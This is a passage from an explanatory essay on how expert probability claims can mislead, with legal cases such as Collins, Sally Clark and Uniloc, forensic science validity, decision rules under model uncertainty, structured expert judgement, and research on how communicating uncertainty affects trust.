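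No one had shown that the characteristics were independent, either. Most men with beards also have moustaches, so multiplying 1 in 10 for a beard by 1 in 4 for a moustache partly counts the same fact twice. If 80% of bearded men had moustaches, 8% of men would have both, not the 2.5% that multiplying gives. That correction alone would change 1 in 12 million to 1 in 3.75 million.

The other error would remain even if every number were right. The 1 in 12 million figure is the chance that a randomly chosen couple would fit the description. The jury needed the chance that the Collinses were innocent given that they fit it, which depends on how many other couples would also fit. Treating the two chances as the same is called the prosecutor's fallacy.

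In an appendix, the judges calculated the chance that a second couple in the area would fit the description, given that at least one did. With 12 million couples, they got about 41%. But only about six million people lived in Los Angeles County in 1960, so 2 million couples is more realistic. The table applies the same formula to other assumptions.

| Chance that a random couple fits | Couples in the area | Chance that a second couple fits |
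|---|---|---|
| 1 in 12 million | 12 million | 42% |
| 1 in 12 million | 2 million | 8% |
| 1 in 3.75 million | 2 million | 24% |
| 1 in 1 million | 2 million | 69% |

The judges' 41% was therefore too high for the prosecutor's own figures. But the chance of a second matching couple rises quickly as the description becomes less rare, and nobody knew how rare it was.

Even a correct calculation would have assumed that the robbers matched the witnesses' description. The judges noted that the witnesses could have been mistaken, or that the driver could have worn a false beard. Malcolm claimed to have shaved off his own beard two weeks before the robbery. Jurors normally weigh such doubts, but the judges, who called mathematics "a veritable sorcerer in our computerized society", thought that few jurors could resist giving too much weight to a number that left those doubts out.

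### One in 73 million

In 1999 an English jury convicted Sally Clark, a solicitor, of murdering her two baby sons. Christopher had died at 11 weeks and Harry, just over a year later, at 8 weeks. The medical experts disagreed about both deaths. The paediatrician Roy Meadow told the jury that in a family like the Clarks, with no smokers, a wage earner and a mother over 26, the chance of a cot death, or sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), was 1 in 8,543. To get the chance of two, Meadow squared the figure:

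1/8,543 × 1/8,543 = about 1 in 73 million

Meadow compared this to backing an 80-to-1 winner of the Grand National horse race four years running. The Court of Appeal's *R v Clark* (2003) records that the defence did not object to the evidence, so nobody considered whether the jury should hear it. A defence expert said that squaring was an oversimplification, and the judge warned jurors not to convict on statistics.

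Squaring 1 in 8,543 to get 1 in 73 million assumes that one cot death in a family doesn't make another more likely, but brothers share genes and a home. If a first cot death made a second ten times as likely, the chance of two would be about 1 in 7.3 million. The 1 in 8,543 figure was also uncertain. In *Sally Clark Appeal*, a statement about the probabilities used at the trial, the statistician Philip Dawid made rough assumptions about the underlying data and found that the true rate could plausibly be three times as high. That alone would change 1 in 73 million to about 1 in 9 million.

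Dawid thought it far more important that the figure, even if correct, did not address the jury's question of why the two babies had died. Double cot deaths are very rare, but so are double murders, so the useful comparison is between how rare each is. The Royal Statistical Society's *Letter from the President to the Lord Chancellor* (2002) made the same point to the government.

Dawid squared the murder rate too, to show how misleading a single figure can be. Of 649,489 babies born in England and Wales in 1996, 14 were classified as murdered in their first year. Squaring that rate gives about 1 in 2.2 billion, so by Meadow's method two cot deaths would be about 29 times as likely as two murders. Dawid's calculation is no better than Meadow's, because a parent who has killed one child is presumably more likely to kill another, and the official count may miss some murders.

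Dawid then made the right comparison with made-up numbers. Suppose two cot deaths happen in 1 in 5 million such families and two murders in 1 in 15 million. Among 150 million families, there would be 30 double cot deaths and 10 double murders. If those are the only possible causes, there is a 75% chance that a family with two dead babies lost both to cot death.

Next, suppose that the medical signs the doctors found would appear in 1 in 20 double murders but only 1 in 100 double cot deaths. The Bayes factor is 5 in favour of murder, which turns prior odds of 1 to 3 into posterior odds of 5 to 3. The probability of murder is then 62.5%, far short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. With different numbers the probability could be much higher or lower, so a case like this depends on the medical evidence.

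Clark lost a first appeal in 2000. The judges accepted that the figure was no help in deciding whether the deaths were natural, but thought the other evidence was overwhelming. Clark won a second appeal in 2003, mainly because the pathologist had not disclosed tests that found bacteria in Harry's spinal fluid, which suggested he might have died of an infection. The judges added that the statistics would probably have been a separate reason to allow the appeal. They suspected that the racing comparison had a major effect on the jury despite the trial judge's warning.

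They also noticed that Clark had received support under a national scheme for parents who had already lost a baby to cot death. The scheme would have been almost pointless if a second cot death were really a 1 in 73 million event.

### A quarter of the profit

A rule of thumb can persuade for years because nobody asks where it came from. When a company infringes a patent, American courts award the owner at least a reasonable royalty. Experts often estimate that royalty by imagining what the two sides would have negotiated. Many experts began with the 25% rule, which gives the patent owner a quarter of the expected profit on the product.

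Uniloc owned a patent on a way to stop people copying software, and a jury found that Microsoft's Product Activation feature infringed it. Uniloc's damages expert, Joseph Gemini, calculated the royalty in two steps:

25% × $10 = $2.50 per copy

$2.50 × 225,978,721 copies = about $565 million

The $10 came from an internal Microsoft document that, as the law firm Paul Weiss describes it, valued the feature at between $10 and $10,000, depending on usage. Using the lowest figure made the estimate look cautious, but a 10% rate would have given $226 million, and a $100 value would have given $5.6 billion. Gemini also compared the total with Microsoft's revenue from the products and found that it was only 2.9% of about $19 billion. The jury awarded $388 million.

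In *Uniloc USA, Inc. v. Microsoft Corporation* (2011), the Federal Circuit held the 25% rule inadmissible. The rule is the same whatever the patent, industry or companies involved, so it is no evidence of what these two companies would have agreed. Experts had defended it as a starting point that they could adjust to the facts, but the judges reasoned that adjusting an arbitrary number leaves an arbitrary result. They also objected to the $19 billion revenue figure, which made almost any award look small even though most of that revenue had nothing to do with the patent.

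*Federal Circuit Breaks the 25 Percent Rule of Thumb* (Shield and Whittle, 2011) reports that the same court had upheld a verdict based on the rule less than a year earlier. The judges explained that they had "passively tolerated" the rule when its validity was not the main issue. Each court that allowed the rule made it look more established, although none had tested it.

The Federal Circuit returned to damages in *EcoFactor v. Google* (2025), this time with all eligible active judges sitting together, which it does only for important questions. EcoFactor had won about $20 million over a smart thermostat patent. Its expert testified that three other companies had agreed to pay a particular royalty per thermostat, and used that rate to calculate what Google owed.

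But each of the three companies had paid a lump sum. Their licences stated that EcoFactor believed the sum reflected the per-unit rate, which is not evidence that the companies had agreed to that rate. At least one licence stated that the payment did not reflect a royalty. EcoFactor's chief executive testified that the sums were based on the rate, but had no sales records to support this.

The majority held that the testimony lacked sufficient facts and ordered a new trial on damages. Google did not have to show that the expert's arithmetic or general method was wrong, because the input number had no support. Two judges dissented in part, arguing that the majority had decided a factual dispute that belonged to the jury. As their objection shows, it can be hard to judge whether an expert has enough evidence without also judging whether the expert is right.

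### How well does screening work?

In all four cases the jury heard the calculation, and appeal judges considered it later. Famous appeals are a biased sample, because a calculation that a trial judge excludes rarely becomes famous. Lawyers may also avoid hiring experts they expect the judge to exclude, and how often that happens can't be measured by counting rulings.

Research suggests that many judges have difficulty screening expert evidence. In 2000 Margaret Kovera and Bradley McAuliff asked 144 Florida judges whether they would admit a psychologist's study. Some read about a sound study and others about one with a serious flaw, such as a missing control group. The flaws made no reliable difference to their decisions. A survey of 400 state judges by Sophia Gatowski and colleagues (2001) found that most supported the Daubert factors, but only about one in twenty clearly understood testability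 or error rates. Both studies are old, and judges may have had more training since.

The wording of the legal test may matter less than lawyers think. If the choice of test mattered, defendants should have moved cases from state to federal court more often in states that still used the older, supposedly looser test. In 2005 Edward Cheng and Albert Yoon looked at how often defendants moved cases this way and found no sign that a state's choice of test made a difference.

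The most detailed evidence concerns forensic science. In 2016 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) reviewed methods that compare features, such as fingerprints or marks on bullets, to decide whether two samples share a source. The council asked whether studies using samples of known origin had shown that examiners get the right answer.

| Method | What PCAST concluded |
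|---|---|
| DNA from one person or a simple mixture | Valid |
| Fingerprints | Valid, but false matches could be as common as 1 in 306 in one study and 1 in 18 in another |
| Firearms | Not yet shown to be valid, with only one suitable study |
| Bite marks | Not valid, and unlikely to become so |

PCAST also cited an FBI study that used DNA to recheck hairs that examiners had judged to match under a microscope. In 11% of the pairs, the hairs came from different people.

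American courts had admitted most of these methods for decades, and Capra reports that most courts did not change course after PCAST's report. The Department of Justice argued that PCAST had accepted too narrow a range of studies as evidence of validity. That objection matters for firearms, where many other studies exist, but it gives less support to examiners who claim certainty. Capra cites a 2006 ruling in which an appeals court allowed testimony that shoe-print matching had a zero error rate.

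Capra reviewed reported federal criminal cases and found overstatement by a forensic expert in about 25% of them. Hiring gives experts a reason to overstate. Capra quotes a judge's account of a survey in which 84% of lawyers said that how firmly an expert supported their side mattered when they chose one, and 64% of experts thought that willingness to draw firm conclusions helped them get hired. Lawyers therefore tend to select overprecise experts before any judge sees them.

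Screening also seems to depend on whether the opposing party can pay for specialists. Google and Microsoft could afford them to challenge a damages model line by line, but many criminal defendants cannot, even though they may lose their liberty. The 2023 amendment gives defence lawyers a clearer argument, but someone still has to notice the flaw and raise it.

### Can judges test validity at all?

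In a partial dissent in Daubert, Chief Justice William Rehnquist worried that the decision would require judges to become "amateur scientists". Supporters of strict screening reply that jurors are no better at science, hear the evidence only once and cannot easily ignore it afterwards. Judges can read the studies, question the experts in a hearing without the jury and explain their decisions, which other judges can correct.

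In *Scientific Expert Testimony and Intellectual Due Process* (1998), the legal philosopher Scott Brewer made a deeper objection, which applies to judges as much as to jurors. He argued, much as Levy did later, that when two qualified experts disagree, a non-expert usually cannot find a good reason in their arguments, manner or credentials to believe one over the other. The choice is then arbitrary, even if it happens to be right, and Brewer thought that people are owed legal decisions with better reasons behind them. He proposed giving the decision to someone with both legal authority and scientific training.

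Brewer's argument is strongest where a dispute depends on the science itself, such as whether bacteria in a baby's spinal fluid were there before death. It is weaker for the cases above. The California judges could see that the prosecutor had no evidence for his numbers without knowing anything about cars or hair, and the Federal Circuit's judges needed only to ask where 25% came from. A layperson can catch some errors of this kind, though a trained doctor can miss one, as the misuse of the 1 in 73 million figure shows.

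*The Consensus Rule* (Cheng, 2022) proposes that courts stop judging validity and instead ask what the relevant expert community believes. Judges would have less to assess, and evidence of agreement is easier to understand than the studies behind it. But the result can depend heavily on whom the court counts as experts. Bite-mark examiners accept bite-mark comparison, while PCAST's scientists did not, so a judge who asked only the examiners would admit the method.

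Federal judges can also appoint a neutral expert under Rule 706. A neutral expert is under no pressure to please a client, but the judge still has to choose the expert and usually cannot check the answer. Judges have seldom used this power. In the early 1990s, only about a fifth of the judges surveyed by the Federal Judicial Center had ever appointed such an expert.

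## How should one decide when the expert's model may be wrong?

A judge who doubts an expert's model can keep it from the jury, but a factory manager, a patient or a government often has to act anyway, and the doubtful model may be the best guide they have. They need a way to use it while allowing for the chance that it is wrong.

### What the calculation leaves out

When an expert calculates a probability, the figure holds only if the expert's argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what this means for rare catastrophes. Call the catastrophe X, and let A stand for "the expert's argument is sound". Then:

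P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The expert's report gives only P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe given that the argument is sound, and the reader has to estimate the rest.

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A careful reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of the catastrophe if it does. Multiplying these two chances gives one in a million. Adding the risk if the argument is sound brings the total to just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the report had called the catastrophe impossible, the total would still be one in a million.

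A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers would be retracted if all journals faced the scrutiny that leading ones do, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20–40 million years from the way it conducts heat, using a theory that did not include radioactivity. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had the right theory, but their model ignored the decay of one form of lithium, and the bomb released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. If the theory, model and calculations each have a 99% chance of being good enough, the chance that all three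 are good enough is about 97%.

Ord and colleagues argue that nearly any doubt about an argument should raise an estimate of one in a billion rather than lower it, because the estimate has almost no room to fall. For the same reason, doubt should lower very high estimates. Suppose the factory expert is 95% sure that the bearing is at fault, but there is a 30% chance that the expert's argument is unsound, in which case the chance that the bearing is at fault is 40%. The manager should then be about 79% sure.

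### The argument about the collider

Ord and colleagues applied the formula to fears that particle accelerators could destroy the Earth. One published calculation for an American accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, put the risk of converting the planet into exotic "strange matter" below two in a billion per year. The calculation took about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

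The safety case for that accelerator did contain a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth having survived billions of years of similar collisions caused by cosmic rays. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that this survival is weak evidence of safety, because anyone able to consider the question must live on a planet that has survived. When they allowed for this, the estimated risk was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year. The flaw was harmless, but nobody noticed it until the accelerator had been running for five years.

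The Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, raised the fear of a black hole that would swallow the Earth. A 2008 safety analysis by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered with three arguments, each of which covers for the failure of the ones before:

- Several physical theories imply that any tiny black hole would evaporate at once.
- If black holes did not evaporate, they would probably keep their electric charge. The Earth would then have trapped those that cosmic rays produce, so its survival suggests that they are harmless.
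- If they neither evaporated nor kept their charge, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Ord and colleagues thought the combined arguments were much stronger than any single one. If three independent arguments each had a one-in-100 chance of being flawed, the chance that all three were flawed would be one in a million. The actual arguments share some physics, so they are not fully independent.

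They still wanted more analysis, though they did not conclude that the collider was dangerous. Destroying the Earth would have killed at least 6.5 billion people, so keeping expected deaths below 1,000 required a risk below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety case had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and nobody had argued for a figure that low.

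*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. Such a figure can describe the risk if the physics is right, but using it as an estimate of the actual risk would require a practically infallible argument.

### Can "you might be wrong" justify anything?

Ord and colleagues argue that the formula does not forbid everything, even if no safety argument is certain. They say nobody knows of any way that dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out.

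The objection is more serious in a dispute about longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a moral priority. Some of the case for preventing human extinction relies on the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that the risk of extinction is high now but will soon fall and stay very low. If the risk stayed high, preventing one catastrophe would gain only a little time before the next. Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, draws on Ord and colleagues to argue that the hypothesis can matter even if it is not probable. Suppose a project saves 1,000 lives according to a model that is 99% likely to be right, and a billion lives according to one with a 1% chance. The expected number of lives saved is about 10 million, nearly all of it from the unlikely model.

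In *The nontrivial probability gambit* (2025), the philosopher David Thorstad objects to this move because anyone can invent more high-stakes possibilities, such as a "time of carols" in which everyone in the future has to listen to Christmas carols for ever. Countless such claims compete and they cannot all be true, so most must have tiny probabilities. A claim therefore needs evidence before we give it a probability of even 1%.

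Thorstad adds that using the move repeatedly greatly reduces expected value, because each step with only a 1% chance of being right divides it by 100. After eight independent steps like this, the probability that all of them are right is one in 10¹⁶, which is so low that the philosopher Bradley Monton would recommend ignoring it.

In comments on Thorstad's essay, Chappell replies that the original post argued from expected value that a high-stakes model's stakes cannot be ignored just because the model is shown to be unlikely or the evidence for it inconclusive. The post did not try to establish any particular probability. Chappell also accepts that some claims deserve vanishingly small probabilities, and that large stakes in the opposite direction could cancel out the model's.

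Both points can be true. The formula needs a value for P(X|not A), and knowing that the model could be wrong doesn't provide one. Physicists had described specific ways a collider might destroy the Earth, which is a reason to give the term some weight. Anyone who says "your model might be wrong" to support a conclusion should explain why an error would point to that conclusion rather than another.

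Part of the disagreement is about expected value itself. If there is no limit to how good an outcome can be, maximising expected value means preferring even a minuscule chance of a large enough prize to a good outcome for certain. Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. People who reject that conclusion need a different way of choosing, even if they accept the same probabilities as everyone else.

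### One choice, four rules

Suppose the factory manager is going to replace the bearing anyway and has to decide how much work to accept next month. In model 1, the worn bearing caused the fall in output. In model 2, the bad steel and the shortage of operators caused it, so replacing the bearing will not help. The table shows the profit, in thousands of pounds, from three actions.

| Action | Profit under model 1 | Profit under model 2 | Average (70% model 1, 30% model 2) | Worst profit | Largest regret |
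|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: accept a large rush order | 100 | –80 | 46 | –80 | 130 |
| B: accept a normal order and test the steel | 60 | 40 | 54 | 40 | 40 |
| C: buy in finished parts and retrain operators | 45 | 50 | 46.5 | 45 | 55 |

An action is dominated if another action does at least as well under every model and better under at least one. Manski's *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* reports that decision theorists agree on avoiding dominated actions. None of these three actions is dominated, so the choice among them depends on which decision rule one uses.

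A manager who trusts model 1 chooses A, which is the best choice if model 1 is certain to be correct. If model 2 is correct, the manager loses £80,000, which is £130,000 worse than the result of the best action.

One rule is to choose the option with the highest average profit. A manager who gives model 1 a 70% chance then chooses B. The rule needs a probability for each model, and it treats a loss of £10,000 as cancelling a gain of £10,000. A has the highest average only if the manager is more than 75% sure of model 1, and C only if the manager is less than 40% sure. The bearing explanation had a posterior probability of 71% when only two explanations were considered, so B is the best choice. A manager who feels 95% sure will choose A, which at the true probability of 71% earns about £6,000 less on average than B and has a 29% chance of a large loss.

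The maximin rule picks the option with the best worst-case result, which is C. It needs no probabilities, but it ignores how likely the worst case is. It would pick C over B even if model 2 had only a 1% chance of being right, giving up £15,000 in nearly every case to gain £10,000 in the rare case where model 2 is right.

**Least regret.** Regret is how much less an action earns than the best action would have earned under the same model. If model 1 is right, C earns 45 and A earns 100, so C's regret is 55. The minimax-regret rule picks the action whose largest regret is smallest, which is B. It needs no probabilities either, and it does not give up a large gain to avoid a slightly worse outcome.

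Manski's *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty* recommends these last two rules to people who cannot give credible probabilities. *Learning Against Nature* (2026) prefers least regret because maximin can lead people to ignore evidence. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 50% chance that the bearing is worn, and then an inspector reports that it is. The inspector could be anything from a pure guesser to perfectly reliable. In the worst case the inspector is guessing, so a maximin manager stays at 50%. If the harm from a wrong belief grows with the square of the error, least regret gives 75%, halfway between the right beliefs for a guesser (50%) and a perfect inspector (100%).

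The regret rule also has a weakness, because adding an option that nobody will take can change which action it selects. Suppose the manager could also bet heavily on model 2, earning 120 if it is right and losing 100 if it is wrong. The largest regret becomes 80 for B and 70 for C, so the rule switches from B to C although the payoffs of B and C have not changed.

Finding out which model is right is often more useful than choosing a rule. If the manager could find out before deciding, the average profit would be 70% × £100,000 + 30% × £50,000 = £85,000, compared with £54,000 for the best action without knowing. A conclusive test would therefore be worth up to £31,000.

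### When the true model is not on the list

All four rules start from a list of models, but the real cause may be one that nobody has mentioned. Suppose the press has a cracked frame, which normal running would make worse. The rush order would then lose £120,000 and the normal order £30,000, while buying in parts would still earn £30,000.

With this third model added, a manager who minimizes the largest regret would choose C, because the largest regret is 60 for B and 55 for C. A manager who averages across the models would also choose C if the cracked frame has more than an 11% chance, with the rest still divided 70/30 between the first two models. A manager who never thought of the frame would have chosen B by either rule.

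*Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (2025) proves that averaging over possible causal structures gives the best decisions on average, provided that the set of models and their probabilities are well specified, but notes that averaging may be worse when they are not. Averaging protects the manager from relying on the wrong one of two models, but not from both being false.

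*Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (2020) proposes scoring an action by its worst result across all models, including unlisted ones. Each unlisted model's result first has a penalty added to it, which grows with the model's distance from the listed ones. If the cracked frame has a penalty of 20, the normal order scores –30 + 20, or –10. If the penalty is 100, the order scores 70 under the cracked frame, so its worst result is the 40 it earns under model 2 and the frame no longer matters. The manager still has to judge how distant an unknown model must be before it can be ignored. According to the textbook chapter *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, the approach draws on control engineering as well as decision theory. *Decision-making under model misspecification* (Ghirri, Marinacci and colleagues, 2026) applies it to climate policy.

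Watson and Holmes (2014), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, suggest testing whether the best action stays the best when the model changes slightly. With only the first two models, action B passes at 70% confidence, since it has the highest average anywhere between 40% and 75%. At 80% confidence the best action is A, but a change of just over five percentage points would reverse the choice. The manager can run this check without knowing the correct probability. It works for small errors, but people may not think to try a model as different as a cracked frame.

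A simpler precaution is to reserve some probability for the possibility that none of the listed models is right, and to prefer actions that are easy to reverse. In some experiments, prompting people to name absent causes reduced their bias towards simple explanations. This may also help them notice models missing from the list.

### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

Another approach is to test the experts. The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a method called the classical model, in which each expert answers two sets of questions. One set is about the unknown quantities that the decision depends on. The other is about quantities in the same field whose true values the analyst knows, or will soon learn, and the experts do not. For each quantity, the expert gives three numbers that they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

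If those stated chances are accurate, about 5% of the true values should fall below the low number, 45% between the low and middle numbers, 45% between the middle and high numbers, and 5% above the high number. The expert's score for statistical accuracy is roughly the probability of a mismatch at least as large as the one observed if the stated chances were right.

| True values in ten questions | Careful expert | Overprecise expert |
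|---|---|---|
| Below the low number | 1 | 3 |
| Between low and middle | 4 | 2 |
| Between middle and high | 5 | 2 |
| Above the high number | 0 | 3 |
| Score for statistical accuracy | 0.68 | 0.002 |

An expert could score well for accuracy by giving uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke also scores how informative the ranges are and multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight. The overprecise expert's narrower ranges would be more informative, but probably not by enough to make up for an accuracy score more than 300 times lower.

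This method also penalises experts for leaving out across-model uncertainty, without anyone having to list the models. A true value outside the expert's range counts against the expert whether the mistake was in the theory, the model or the arithmetic.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert Forecasting with and without Uncertainty Quantification and Weighting*, analysed data from 530 experts who had answered 580 such test questions. The baseline combined the experts' middle numbers with equal weights. Combining their whole ranges with equal weights improved on this by 46%, and weighting the experts by their scores improved on it by 65%. Most of the gain therefore came from asking for ranges.

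The weights might look good only because the analysts chose them to fit the test questions. A separate analysis calculated the weights from 80% of the questions in each study and checked them on the rest. Scored weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies, which would happen only about one time in 1,000 if scoring made no difference.

*The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* questions whether giving experts different weights helps. Caution is reasonable because ten or twenty test questions give only a rough estimate of an expert's reliability, and an expert who does well on them may do badly on a different kind of question. The election model with 27 equally weighted variables did well partly because nobody had to estimate the weights. Cooke's results suggest that different weights can still be worthwhile, but analysts without good test questions do better to ask every expert for a range and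 weight the ranges equally.

Averaging experts' single best guesses is riskier. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, reports that the errors in these guesses seem to be very fat-tailed, meaning enormous errors are fairly common. One wild guess can then dominate the average, and adding more experts may not bring it closer to the truth.

Cooke writes in the magazine Resources that experts' citations and status do not predict how well they forecast. Jurors who rely on credentials, as those in the PCB trial did when the testimony was technical, may therefore be using a poor guide to forecasting skill. Credentials may still help jurors tell experts from non-experts, even if they do little to rank the experts.

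Scoring experts' predictions cannot help much with unprecedented events such as the destruction of the Earth, because there are no earlier cases to test them on. Ord and colleagues suggest checking whether the same model correctly predicts smaller, more frequent disasters, having other people repeat the calculations independently, and setting a team that tries to demonstrate the risk against one that tries to assess it objectively.

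### Manski's case against false certainty

These methods work only if experts report their uncertainty. Manski calls the usual alternative "incredible certitude", and Manski (2011), in *Policy analysis with incredible certitude*, names six forms of it. Several match cases described earlier:

- **Conventional certitude** is treating a figure as accurate because everyone uses it, like the 25% rule for patent royalties.
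- **Duelling certitudes** are confident predictions that contradict one another, like those of the two factory experts.
- **Conflating science and advocacy** is choosing assumptions to reach a conclusion decided in advance, as the entrepreneur did when dating the change after the second startup.
- **Wishful extrapolation** is assuming without good evidence that a result from one place holds in another.
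- **Illogical certitude** is drawing a firm conclusion from faulty reasoning, like the prosecutor's fallacy.

The sixth is media overreach, in which journalists report findings with more confidence than the evidence supports.

Manski instead proposes reporting only what credible assumptions support, even if that is a range. Suppose the press maker has records for 80 of its 100 presses, and 20 of those 80 had a worn bearing. If the 20 presses without records are similar, the fault rate is 25%. Without that assumption, the rate could be anything from 20%, if none of those 20 had the fault, to 40%, if all of them did. Economists call this partial identification. The manager can apply a rule such as least regret to the whole range, or decide whether the assumption is believable enough to narrow it.

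Experts probably do express false certainty in response to incentives, as people often say in its defense. Lawyers look for experts who will give firm opinions, and an adviser may leave out a condition to protect a job. In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, Manski (2018) examines such reasons and concludes that false certainty is appealing in limited contexts at most and should not be general practice. A shared number can help people coordinate, as it did for traders who quoted correlations from the copula model. But an expert who reports only that the bearing is to blame has in effect chosen action A for the manager.

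### Does admitting uncertainty cost an expert trust?

Experts may fear that admitting uncertainty will make the public trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments, with 4,249 people, that tested this. In one, participants read that about 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. Some also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and others read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table gives the combined effects in standard deviations, compared with stating no uncertainty.

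| How the text stated uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| As a numerical range | –0.15 | –0.03 (no reliable effect) |
| In words | –0.55 | –0.21 |

It is reasonable to trust an uncertain number slightly less than a certain one. A loss of trust in the source would be a better reason for experts to stay silent about uncertainty, but giving a numerical range caused almost no such loss. In a later experiment on the live BBC News website, 1,531 readers of an article on unemployment answered questions about it. A range made readers see the figure as less certain but did not reduce their trust in it or in the statisticians.

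Later studies mostly agree. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) surveyed 10,519 people and found that giving a range around COVID-19 statistics might slightly reduce trust in the number but did not affect trust in its source. In *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026) combined 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust in the source, and 23 of the studies individually showed no effect. Only seven studies had no major problems with their methods, but those seven gave the same result. Most of the studies used invented situations with no real communicator, so they are weaker evidence about a doctor or engineer whom the listener already knows.

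The average effect of communicating uncertainty may hide differences between people. Van der Bles and colleagues found that attitudes to immigration did not change how people reacted to uncertainty about migration figures. But in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) concluded that the effect depends on whether the evidence fits what people already believe. They had expected uncertainty to reduce trust more when the evidence supports people's beliefs.

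The effect of communicating uncertainty also depends on the kind of uncertainty. *A Review of the Effects of Uncertainty in Science Communication* found that most of the negative effects came from experiments in which scientists disagreed with one another, while error ranges and probabilities had only positive or neutral effects. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) also found a small negative effect of disagreement. This is a problem for experts who want to report across-model uncertainty, because saying that two good models give different answers sounds like a disagreement.

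Experts who don't disclose uncertainty can lose trust later. In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues gave 800 people an invented statement from a health authority that a new COVID-19 vaccine had no link to inflammation of the heart muscle. When the findings changed, stating uncertainty at the start protected the authority against a loss of trust. *Media Representations of Science during the First Wave of the COVID-19 Pandemic* describes similar research by Kreps and Kriner, in which playing down the uncertainty of COVID-19 models raised trust immediately but risked damaging it if the projections proved wrong. An expert who expects to advise the same people again therefore has more reason to be open about uncertainty than one who doesn't, such as a witness hired for a single trial.

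*Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* reports that it also helps if experts raise the doubts themselves. Students who read news articles about cancer research found the scientists more trustworthy, and no less expert, when they had pointed out the limits of their own work. This seems to conflict with Lohre's finding that speakers looked less competent when they admitted gaps in their knowledge. The difference may be that describing a small sample is a criticism of the study, while saying "I don't know enough to choose" is an admission of personal ignorance.

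An engineer who cannot tell which of two models is right can give the manager a range that covers both, such as 92 to 128 tonnes of output. This should reduce the manager's trust only slightly. But van der Bles and colleagues found that halving or doubling the width of a range made no reliable difference to how uncertain people thought the number was, probably because they had nothing to compare it with. The manager may treat 92 to 128 tonnes much like 105 to 115 unless the engineer explains what the range means for the decision, for example that the rush order needs at least 115 tonnes and the factory may well fall short.
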